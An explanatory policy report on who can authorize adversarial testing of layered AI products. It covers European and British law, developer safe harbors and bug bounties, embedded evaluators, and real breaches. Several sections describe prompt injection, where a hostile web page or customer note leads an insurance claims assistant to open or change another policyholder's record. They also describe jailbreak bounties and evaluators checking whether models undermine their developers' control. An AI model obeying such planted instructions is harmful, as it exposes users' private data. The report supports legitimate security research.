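These laws fit security flaws better than other AI failures. A policyholder who can see a stranger's medical details has found a vulnerability in the usual sense. But neither law is much use to a researcher studying whether some policyholders get ruder or less generous answers than others, because that probably isn't a vulnerability in the same sense.

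The duty to report quickly is also awkward for a layered product. Suppose a hostile web page causes the assistant to open the wrong file. The flaw may be in the model, the software company's instructions or the access rights of the assistant's login, and a researcher is unlikely to know which within 24 hours. It would be sensible to tell all the companies involved as well as the Belgian center.

Portugal's list of banned methods rules out some useful tests. Getting the assistant to change a real policyholder's phone number would alter data, so the researcher would have to stop at showing that the assistant was about to do it. Portugal also bans social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access. Prompt injection is similar, but it tricks a program. Read literally, the ban would not cover it, but a researcher may not want to rely on a reading that has not been tested in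 court.

Germany's draft law would have worked differently, by providing that a qualifying act is not "unauthorized" in the first place. This would have covered reading or altering protected data where necessary to find the flaw. Testers could have reported the flaw to the federal agency, which would have suited those who couldn't tell which layer was at fault. Germany's governing coalition collapsed two days after the ministry published the draft, and the draft never became law. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security researchers in its 2025 agreement. A tester in Germany should check whether the law has changed since then before relying on any of these protections.

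### Britain's long-promised defense

In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said that the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they met certain safeguards. The CyberUp Campaign, which has lobbied for a defense for years, called this a major breakthrough in *Security Minister* (2025). In February 2026 the Conservative opposition proposed requiring the government to review the need for one, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records. In May 2026 the government announced plans for a National Security Bill, including reform of the Act.

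That bill had not appeared by early December. On December 3, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) said the bill would include new rules on ransom payments, but didn't mention researchers. (The similarly named *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026*, which Parliament has already passed, is a different law.) For now, a British tester has no statutory defense for good-faith research and needs consent.

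If the plans go ahead as reported, the defense will give almost no protection to people who test AI products. It would cover scanning, which can reveal that the plugin vendor has left a database open to the internet, but not typing hostile prompts into a chat window. A researcher would also have to stop as soon as they found a possible flaw, before confirming it, and many odd chatbot replies turn out not to be flaws.

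The other conditions are also restrictive. Testers would need an accreditation that only about 300 people hold, in a workforce of nearly 70,000, according to Recorded Future News. They would have to do the tests personally, and the plans don't address AI agents. An attack model that sends prompts unsupervised would presumably not qualify. These details come from unnamed sources, and the Home Office said in May that it was still refining its proposal, so the conditions could improve.

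Evidence published by the UK Parliament proposes a much broader alternative, a defense that depends on the balance of harm and benefit, proportionality, and the researcher's intent and competence. This would suit AI testing far better because it doesn't mention a particular technique. But researchers would be less sure whether the defense covered them, since a court would weigh these factors only after someone had been charged.

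The same reform is also meant to give the police the Cybercrime Risk Orders they want, civil orders that could restrict a suspect's activities before there is enough evidence to prosecute. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reports that a senior official at the National Crime Agency expects them in late 2027 or early 2028. He was talking about high-risk offenders who may go on causing harm during a long investigation, but a researcher with no statutory defense might reasonably ask how the police would distinguish researchers from those offenders.

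British companies complain that rivals in several countries, including Germany and Belgium, work under less restrictive laws. That seems right about Belgium, but it may not be right about Germany, where a court convicted the programmer in the Modern Solution case after he reported a security flaw.

Legal protection for a tester in one country may not extend to another. The Computer Misuse Act can apply if either the tester or the targeted computer is in Britain, so a tester in London who attacks a server in Brussels can meet every Belgian condition and still commit a British offense. A message to the claims assistant may pass through servers in several countries, and the tester may not know which.

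### When the owner's consent isn't enough

No company in the chain could authorize a test of whether an image model can produce indecent images of children. Making or possessing such images is a crime in Britain, including realistic ones made with AI, so a developer testing its own model risked committing the crime if the model produced one.

In November 2025 the government announced a scheme to fix this. It would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorized testers, who could also check for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. In January a minister told the House of Lords that the Crime and Policing Bill would introduce an "AI model testing defence" (Hansard, *House of Lords*, 2026). The bill had become law by mid-May, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026).

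The defense to the image offenses does not give authorized testers a right to enter anyone's computer, so they still need a company to provide access to its model or a copy of the weights. As announced, the scheme was optional for developers, though the children's charity NSPCC argued that testing should be compulsory. The scheme is aimed at models that generate images. It could cover a finished image app if the app's owner cooperated, but it does not cover testing whether the claims assistant leaks records.

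The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also assures companies that simulate attacks, and its *Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS)* sets out how it thinks they should do so. Customers learn from this assurance that a testing company is competent, but the company would still need consent from whoever runs the systems it attacks.

### How EU financial firms bring in their suppliers

If the insurer is in the EU, its regulator may require a test that covers several layers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Regulators select firms, generally the larger ones, that must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The testers work on the firm's live systems and imitate the attackers most likely to target it. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and most of the firm's staff don't know it is happening.

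The test must cover the firm's critical or important functions, including those it has outsourced. Paying claims is surely one of them. An assistant that answers customers' questions about claims may not be, but the customer records behind it probably support a critical or important function. Testers trying to reach those records would likely try the assistant.

DORA deals with suppliers' consent mainly through contracts. When a supplier's technology supports a critical or important function, the firm's contract must oblige the supplier to take part in these tests and cooperate fully. The firm therefore gets this commitment when it signs the contract, which is when it has the most bargaining power. It must also ensure that the supplier participates, and it remains responsible for the test throughout. DORA doesn't itself give the firm's testers permission to enter the supplier's servers.

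This works best for suppliers that deal directly with the insurer, such as the software company and perhaps the plugin vendor. The reseller, the search company and the model provider have contracts with the software company, which would have to get matching promises from them. But the software company has much less influence over Amazon than a large insurer has over the software company. A general promise to cooperate with penetration tests might also not count as the prior authorization that Anthropic requires for jailbreaking, so the insurer should get that authorization separately in writing.

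Some suppliers have a good reason to refuse. For example, an attack on the plugin vendor's live servers could disrupt customers outside finance or expose their data. DORA allows pooled testing in that situation. The vendor and the financial firms agree in writing that the vendor will hire the outside testers, and one designated firm directs a single test for several firms. That test then counts as the required test for each firm that took part.

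Pooled testing solves much of the authority problem at the vendor's layer, because the company that controls the servers hires the testers. It also saves the vendor from having a dozen insurers attack the same database separately. But the test covers only services the vendor provides to financial firms, and the vendor has to agree to it. An agreement with the plugin vendor also wouldn't cover the search company.

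This test comes closest, of those European law requires, to testing the assembled product, but its purpose is narrower than a red team's. The testers want to know whether an attacker could steal the insurer's records or stop the insurer from paying claims. They have no particular reason to check whether the assistant gives bad advice about a flooded basement.

### What the EU AI Act tests

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing, but of models rather than whole products. The duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, providers of new models in the group have had to evaluate them, and to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks.

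A provider hardly needs anyone's permission to attack its own model. The duty to test concerns risks that could affect a whole market or society, such as help with making weapons. It would clearly cover a test of the nerve gas prompt, but not a test of whether Claude opens the neighbor's file when a particular software company connects it to a particular database.

The European Commission can also test these models itself, through its AI Office. It may do so if a provider's documents aren't enough to determine whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts for the testing. It can request access to the model through its normal interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses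 access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A tester sent by the Commission doesn't depend on the provider's goodwill, and so has the strongest authority of any outside tester of a model in Europe. That authority covers the model, but the Commission can also supervise a finished AI system if the same company developed both the system and the model inside it, as with Anthropic's own Claude app. The claims assistant doesn't meet that condition, and a demand to Anthropic for access to Claude wouldn't let the tester into the plugin vendor's database.

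Britain relies more on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute is evaluating the latest models after working with their developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The minister responsible promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but the announcement doesn't propose a power to demand access for testers.

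### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act has little detail on who should do a provider's testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more. It is a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and Meta refused.

Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, as well as testing the models themselves. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call for applicants that stays open for 20 business days. The second exception could be generous to a company that sets very high standards for evaluators.

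Once a model is on the market, signatories also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, which evaluators can prompt without having to jailbreak it first. Signatories publish the criteria they use to choose evaluators.

Under the Code, a signatory may not sue those evaluators or close their accounts because of their tests or what they publish, as long as the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. The evaluators must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

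This gives evaluators more protection than most outside testers get, because it combines a legal safe harbor with a technical one. But it covers only the evaluators that a company has accepted, and only that company makes the commitment. If an accepted evaluator of Claude tried the same attacks on the claims assistant through Bedrock, Amazon's signature on the Code would offer little protection, because Amazon signed as a provider of its own models. The plugin vendor has made no commitment at all.

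Under the Code, signatories must evaluate a model in conditions that match how people are expected to use it, including the tools it can call. Anthropic might therefore connect Claude to an imitation customer database and see whether a hostile web page gets it to open the wrong record. That would be a useful test of Claude, but it could miss a mistake in the software company's login, which exists only in the real product.

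### The application owner's own duties

The AI Act imposes testing duties on finished products that are "high-risk", though these duties have yet to take effect. The category includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. An assistant that answers questions about storm damage is probably not high-risk. If the software company added a feature that priced health policies, it would have to test the system and make it resilient against outsiders' attempts to manipulate it.

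The Act doesn't give the software company any right to attack its suppliers' servers to do this. It requires the company and the suppliers of its tools, services or components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt. The company could ask the other suppliers for permission to test in the same agreement, and they would find it hard to justify refusing, because the company needs that permission to check its product's resilience.

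## What do safe-harbor promises protect?

The software company can ask its suppliers for permission to test when it signs their contracts, but an independent researcher has nothing to bargain with and depends on safe harbors. By early 2024, many companies offered them for research on their websites and networks, but few AI developers had extended them to attacks on a model.

### Seven developers in 2024

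Longpre and colleagues compared the public policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. They recorded whether each company had a program for outside researchers, whether it promised not to sue those researchers, how openly it enforced its rules, and whether suspended users could appeal.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had legal safe harbors for security research, such as finding a way into somebody else's account. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere made no explicit promise about lawsuits, but it allowed adversarial attacks if the researcher reported any harmful output immediately. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. Midjourney suspended researchers more often than any other company, as far as Longpre and colleagues knew.

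OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues, who still found the scope of the new wording unclear. The change suggests that a developer can revise its policy quickly if it wants to.

Longpre and coauthors also drew on informal discussions with colleagues who test AI models. Researchers who couldn't predict a company's reaction had a reason to choose milder attacks, or to test text replies and avoid images and tools. Avoiding tools would weaken testing of the claims assistant the most, because its worst failures involve them. Longpre and coauthors call their sample imperfect because it leaves out people who were too worried to start. It may therefore understate the problem.

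*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a developer would treat good-faith research as authorized, waive the terms that forbid it, and promise not to sue. The developer would not be the sole judge of good faith. Under the technical one, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, offer an appeal, and restore any account it had closed over good-faith work. In return, researchers would test only the systems the developer listed and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, and would stop testing if they came across other people's data.

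*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief, reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbors. It also states that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. But the brief relies on the 2024 review and shares several authors with it, so it is weak evidence about what had changed by 2025.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) also took the argument for a safe harbor to policymakers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* noted that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but does not yet do the same for research on AI safety.

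### What HackerOne's statement promises

HackerOne's AI safe harbor of January 2026 gives companies a standard text to adopt. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but decided that companies should not wait for it.

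The statement protects "Good Faith AI Research", so its scope depends mostly on how HackerOne defines that term. The researcher must be testing, evaluating, investigating or correcting a potential flaw, vulnerability or "unintended outcome" in an AI system. The work must be designed to avoid harming anyone, and the researcher must use the findings primarily to make the system or its users safer.

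The AI definition is broader than HackerOne's definition of ordinary security research, which covers only research whose sole purpose is to find security flaws and vulnerabilities. A researcher who checks whether the claims assistant is ruder to some policyholders than to others is looking for an unintended outcome, so the AI definition covers the test. Belgium's and Portugal's laws probably don't cover it.

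HackerOne's examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition include holding back findings until the company pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competing product.

If the software company adopted the statement, it would make three promises to a good-faith researcher.

The first promise is a limited exemption from any of the company's terms that would interfere with the research. For example, if the software company bans automated messages, the researcher could still run an attack model against the assistant. But the company can waive only its own rules. If it had copied Anthropic's ban on jailbreaking into its terms, it could waive the copy, but Anthropic's original would still apply.

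In the second promise, the software company agrees not to take legal action against the researcher or report them, even if they bypass technical protections on the system. This goes further than a promise not to sue because the company also agrees not to call the police, though the insurer and the plugin vendor still could.

The third promise applies if someone else takes legal action. If the researcher asked, the software company would "take steps to make known" that the research was in good faith, to the extent it had the information. It would not pay for a lawyer or cover a judgment. In a dispute with the plugin vendor, a letter from the software company might persuade a prosecutor that the researcher meant no harm, but it would not show that the vendor had consented.

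All three promises apply only to research that someone reports to the company while its program is active. Read literally, that leaves a researcher unprotected until they report, and perhaps permanently if they find nothing. A researcher who found nothing could send a short report saying so.

The statement makes no separate promise about accounts. The exemption from the terms removes one reason to close a researcher's account, but an automatic filter could still lock it, and the statement provides no appeal. It therefore offers a legal safe harbor and, at most, part of the technical one that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

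### Where the statement stops

Adopters can't authorize research on other companies' AI systems. This limit protects suppliers. If the software company could authorize research on its suppliers' systems, any customer of the plugin vendor could change a setting on HackerOne to invite strangers to attack the vendor's database.

The statement clearly covers only the limerick among the three earlier prompts. Testing the nerve gas prompt would still require the model provider's permission, and opening the neighbor's file would require the plugin vendor's. The software company's promise is least useful for the file test, which would be the best way for policyholders to learn whether their records are safe.

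The statement covers an AI system "owned or controlled by" the adopter, which leaves it unclear how the promise applies when one company owns a model and another runs it. If Anthropic adopted the statement, the promise might extend to Claude on Bedrock, because Anthropic owns the model even though Amazon runs it. A cautious researcher would want Anthropic to confirm that. Either way, AWS would have made no such promise, and its ban on circumventing safety filters would still apply.

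According to the HackerOne guide for adopters, clear authorization may also help a company show that a researcher's access was not a data breach, which some privacy laws would require it to report. That argument would be hard to make about the neighbor's file, because the software company never had the right to authorize access to the vendor's server.

### Who has adopted it?

HackerOne doesn't appear to publish a list or count of companies that have adopted the AI statement. Its launch announcement, HackerOne (2026), names Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and Lufthansa among its customers, but customers haven't necessarily adopted the statement.

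HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor, for ordinary security research, by default in every new program, but a company has to choose the AI version separately. A researcher could easily see that a program has a safe harbor and wrongly assume that it covers hostile prompts. Researchers can check the program's page, where HackerOne displays a badge for each safe harbor. Once a company has turned on the AI version, it has to ask HackerOne to turn it off.

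The badge also doesn't expand the list of systems that researchers may test. If the software company's program lists its website but not the claims assistant, the assistant remains out of scope even if the company adopts the AI statement.

HackerOne compares its standard texts to Creative Commons licenses, which let people reuse a photograph or an article without negotiating with its owner. The comparison is fair for the wording, but a standard license is useful because many people use it. Without adoption figures, there is no way to tell whether HackerOne's text is used widely enough to be useful in that way.

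HackerOne advises companies that adopt its safe-harbor statement not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. It recommends looking to common research practice if the company and the researcher disagree. This is good advice, but it appears in the guide for companies, not in the statement researchers rely on, so a researcher might have trouble holding a company to it.

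### Anthropic's disclosure policy

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic tells security researchers how to report flaws and promises not to take legal action against those who comply. The policy covers technical flaws in Anthropic's websites, applications and other internet-facing systems, but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of prompts and replies.

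Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks and gives an email address for them, asking for enough detail to reproduce the problem. But its usage policy forbids attempting a jailbreak without prior authorization, and its safe harbor does not cover the attempt. Someone who finds a jailbreak by accident has little to worry about, but someone who plans to spend a month looking for one should get authorization first.

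Anthropic has paid for this kind of work through a separate program. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* describes a bounty for "universal" jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of subjects. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later round, in which Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system. The company was mainly interested in jailbreaks that could help someone misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge. The nerve gas prompt is close to what Anthropic was paying for, but a trick that worked only on that one question would not have qualified, and neither would a request for the neighbor's file. A researcher should check which rounds are open before relying on either announcement.

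Anthropic also excludes systems that belong to other companies, including its contractors, "even where under an Anthropic domain". A tester can't rely on the domain name to tell what is in scope, because a page with Anthropic's name in its address may run on a server that Anthropic can't authorize anyone to attack.

Researchers must not tell a third party about a flaw until Anthropic has given written notice. Anthropic says it only wants to coordinate the timing, and that researchers may freely report similar flaws in other companies' services. But if the software company hires a tester who finds a flaw in one of Anthropic's own servers, the software company is a third party. The tester may lose the safe harbor by warning the client immediately, but if the tester waits, the client keeps using a service with a known flaw. The tester and the client should settle this with Anthropic before the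 test starts.

Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher made a good-faith effort, though it says it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows the rules. Longpre and colleagues objected in 2024 to clauses that leave this kind of decision to the company, and HackerOne now advises companies against them.

### OpenAI's bounties

In its brief general disclosure policy, OpenAI encourages good-faith research but makes no promise about lawsuits, and it refers researchers to its bug bounty page for detailed rules. When OpenAI launched that bounty in April 2023, participants had to keep any flaw confidential until OpenAI allowed them to release it, which it aimed to do within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). OpenAI would deny safe harbor to anyone who used threats or extortion. An academic who wants to rely on the broader wording OpenAI added in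 2024 should confirm that it is still in the rules.

In March 2026, OpenAI added a second bounty, for safety problems that don't qualify as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Unusually, it pays for attacks on agents, which are AI products that take actions for a user. A qualifying report might show that hostile text on a web page can make ChatGPT's agent leak a user's private information. SecurityWeek reports that the program follows the security bounty's rules, with several additions.

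One of the additions requires researchers who test risks involving MCP, the standard for connecting models to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third parties involved. If a plugin vendor forbids security testing, OpenAI's permission doesn't lift the ban. So a researcher testing whether a hostile note in a customer record can take over ChatGPT also needs the vendor's permission, even though OpenAI would pay for the finding.

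OpenAI also requires an agent attack of this kind to work at least half the time. This makes sense because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single success might be a fluke. But a researcher has to repeat the attack several times to prove the rate. Each attempt may send another strange request to the vendor, which might be less willing to overlook many of them than one.

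OpenAI's program excludes jailbreaks, for example getting a model to use rude language or return information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI periodically runs private bounties for particular harms, such as help with biological weapons, and researchers can apply to join them.

The program covers OpenAI's own products. If the claims assistant ran on an OpenAI model, it would still be the software company's product, and a researcher who attacked it could not easily claim that OpenAI had invited the test.

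### How GitHub handles a flaw in someone else's system

GitHub, a code-hosting service, has thought more carefully than most companies about research that extends into other companies' systems. Its safe harbor treats good-faith research under its bug bounty program as authorized under both the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's computer-access law, which is less favorable to testers than the federal law.

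GitHub tells researchers that it can't authorize research on another company's behalf, can't bind that company, and won't pay to defend them if that company sues. If a report affects another company, GitHub may share the technical content only after telling the researcher and getting the company's written promise not to take legal action over the report. GitHub won't share the researcher's name or contact details without the researcher's written permission.

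If the software company adopted the same rules, a researcher could report that the assistant opens the wrong files without immediately exposing themselves to the plugin vendor. The vendor would learn the details only after giving up its right to sue over the report. The vendor might still identify the researcher from its own logs, and GitHub warns that a court could order GitHub to hand over information.

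This procedure protects the researcher but puts others at some risk. A vendor whose lawyers refuse to sign might not receive the details it needs to fix its server, and policyholders' records would stay exposed while the two companies argued. The software company could reduce that risk by disconnecting the plugin in the meantime, if the insurer could manage without it.

The rules differ most in what they cover and in how they deal with other companies.

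| Whose promise | What it covers | What it does about other companies |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's AI statement | Good-faith research on the adopter's AI systems | Confirms the researcher's good faith on request |
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Technical flaws in Anthropic's systems, but not attacks on its models | Excludes their systems and asks researchers to follow their rules |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Attacks on OpenAI's agents, but not jailbreaks | Requires researchers to comply with their terms when testing MCP |
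| GitHub's safe harbor | Security research under its bounty program | Withholds report details until they promise not to sue |

### Inviting evaluators inside

The largest developers have begun to let a few chosen evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators don't need a safe harbor because they have an agreement with the developer. They can also see things that no outside researcher could find by typing prompts.

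In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. The company wants evaluators to examine that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

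The first results come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

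*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written earlier, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole publication, but Anthropic redacted nothing. This is probably because these reviewers had read only an internal report, while the later team had seen much more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Reviewers with better access and stronger rights to publish can therefore still produce a report with more missing from it.

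OpenAI took a more limited approach. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations assess OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring, and how well its models follow their intended goals. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

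Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to train and control them. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it couldn't do. Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation in a six-week pilot to see how well those tests work, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

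NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees, but calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable. Both points seem right, since six weeks is long enough to find weaknesses in a company's tests but is less access than an employee gets.

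None of this authorizes anyone to attack the claims assistant. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can give its evaluators access to the plugin vendor's database. These evaluators are also answering different questions. A team studying whether a model tries to escape its developer's control, for example, has no reason to look for a badly configured login at an insurance software company.

Invited access also lets the developer choose who tests its product. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programs, and that applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing back. OpenAI also selects and commissions a network of outside red teamers. Some of them work as little as five to ten hours a year, Johnson found on OpenAI's website. A safe harbor is open to people the developer would never have invited,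 including those likely to embarrass it.

### Could an attacker hide behind a safe harbor?

That openness is also the main reason to worry about safe harbors. Someone who wanted nerve gas instructions could claim to be testing a safeguard. A developer that had promised not to close researchers' accounts would then have to work out whether the claim was true, and might hesitate to suspend an attacker it would otherwise have suspended immediately.

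The proposal's supporters reply that a safe harbor protects people because of how they act, not because they call themselves researchers. In a summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of them explain that the protection depends on obeying the law and following strict disclosure rules. A company or a court can check afterwards whether someone did so. Someone who sold the instructions or stole customers' data would have broken the rules, and the company could sue as if it had never made the promise. Supporters also argue that account bans hurt honest researchers more than attackers. A researcher who loses an account will often give up, which leaves flaws for attackers to find.

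This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a company loses little by waiting to see how someone behaves before it sues. It is less convincing for account suspensions, which developers use partly to stop harm while it is happening. If a review exposes a fake researcher a month later, that person already has the instructions.

Longpre and colleagues recognize that telling researchers from attackers is the hard part of a technical safe harbor, and suggest two ways to do it. In the first, developers would let universities and nonprofits decide which researchers get access. Each organization would have its own keys to the model and be responsible for any misuse of them. In the second, researchers would register their plans before they began, including their names, the dangerous subjects they meant to explore and the dates. If a filter flagged an account, the company could compare its prompts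 with the registered plan. It could suspend an account that had no plan, and a registered researcher who was suspended could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

Registration would make it much harder for an impostor to claim protection, but it would also narrow the safe harbor, because protection would depend partly on credentials and not only on good conduct. One suggested check is whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution. The artist whose account Midjourney kept suspending might not have passed it.

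Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully engage with the counterarguments and call for more research on the trade-offs. Companies also worry about their intellectual property, because admitting more researchers to a program gives more people a chance to break its confidentiality rules.

In a layered product, the company that makes the promise may not be the one that has to tell real researchers from impostors. If the software company offered a safe harbor for the claims assistant, strangers' hostile prompts would reach the model provider through the software company's account. The provider has promised those strangers nothing and might suspend the account. Before inviting researchers, the software company could ask the provider for a separate testing account.

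## Which failures go untested when no one can authorize the whole product?

Even if every company behind the claims assistant tests its own layer carefully and finds nothing wrong, the assistant could show one policyholder another's file, because each company checks for something different. This is a cross-layer failure, which arises from how two or more layers interact and may not appear when each is tested alone.

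### How sound layers make a faulty product

The search company tests whether its tool returns web pages accurately. If a page about storm claims contains a sentence telling AI models to open a certain customer's file, an accurate tool returns that sentence with the rest of the page. The plugin vendor tests whether its server answers valid requests, and the request for the file is valid. The model provider tests whether the model follows instructions, and the model follows the one on the page. The provider may also test whether the model ignores instructions from strangers, but it has to guess what those instructions will look like and what the model will be connected to.

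Combining permissions can also let an assistant do things that no single tool could do alone. The records plugin can read a policyholder's medical details but can only send them back to the assistant, while the search tool can contact outside websites but can't read any records. An assistant that has both can read the details and send them to an outside website.

Sometimes each company assumes that another one filters out hostile text. The plugin vendor may expect the software company to remove it from customers' notes before the model reads them, while the software company expects the reseller's filter to catch it. That filter may check only for dangerous or abusive content, so it would block the nerve gas prompt but let through a polite note asking the model to change a phone number. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says more generally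 that defenses for AI systems rarely combine well, and lists guarantees for the whole system among the field's open problems.

A layer can also change after the test. Suppose the software company tests the assistant in March, and in May the plugin vendor adds the names and phone numbers of other household members to each record. The assistant can now reveal a spouse's number, even though the software company's code hasn't changed. A new version of the model could cause similar trouble if it obeys text on web pages more readily than the old one. The software company might not hear about either change until a policyholder complains.

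### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and other Microsoft 365 data. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw, catalogued publicly as CVE-2025-32711, that could have let an outsider obtain some of that data. Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, had found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed it on its own side, so customers didn't have to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft also said nobody had exploited it.

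Microsoft ran the assistant and the services that held the emails and files, so one company could both permit the research and fix the flaw. It had a bounty program for Copilot, which it expanded that year according to SecurityWeek, and its testing rules encourage testers to attack its AI systems from their own tenants. If Aim Labs did that, it probably didn't need to ask anyone for permission.

The catalog entry, as GCVE (2025) reproduces it, has two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST. Part of the difference is that Microsoft marked the flaw as affecting components beyond the one that contained it, and NIST didn't. So the official record is inconsistent about whether this was a cross-layer failure.

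The second product, Drift, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift access tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

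The breach did not stem from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, according to Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. By August 28, Google had confirmed that the attacker had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Google revoked Drift's Workspace tokens and disabled the connection. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16. Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired to investigate, traced the intrusion back to March, according to the summary of its findings in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*.

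The evidence that missing permission caused this breach is weak. The attacker took the tokens from systems that Salesloft controlled and could have hired someone to test. But Salesloft could not have authorized a tester to find out how much access the tokens gave at Salesforce or Google. Although the breach involved an AI product, nobody needed to trick a model, and the same thing could have happened to a connected calendar.

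In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, traced a breach to a small third-party AI tool. Attackers had compromised the tool's connection to Google Workspace and got into a Vercel employee's account. The compromise potentially affected hundreds of users at many organizations. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that Nudge Security's chief technology officer linked the tool to Context.ai, which makes AI office software. Vercel was still investigating at the time, with Mandiant's help.

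Even if every supplier had consented, a test of Vercel's products might have missed this, because few people would think to list an employee's office software as a layer.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Salesloft Drift | Vercel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers involved | The assistant and the Microsoft services connected to it | Drift, Salesforce and Google Workspace | An outside AI tool, Google Workspace and Vercel |
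| Who found the weakness | Aim Labs | An attacker | An attacker |
| Whose permission | Probably Microsoft's, through its standing rules | Nobody's | Nobody's |
| Who fixed it | Microsoft | Salesloft, Salesforce and Google | Google reportedly deleted the account behind the tool's connection |

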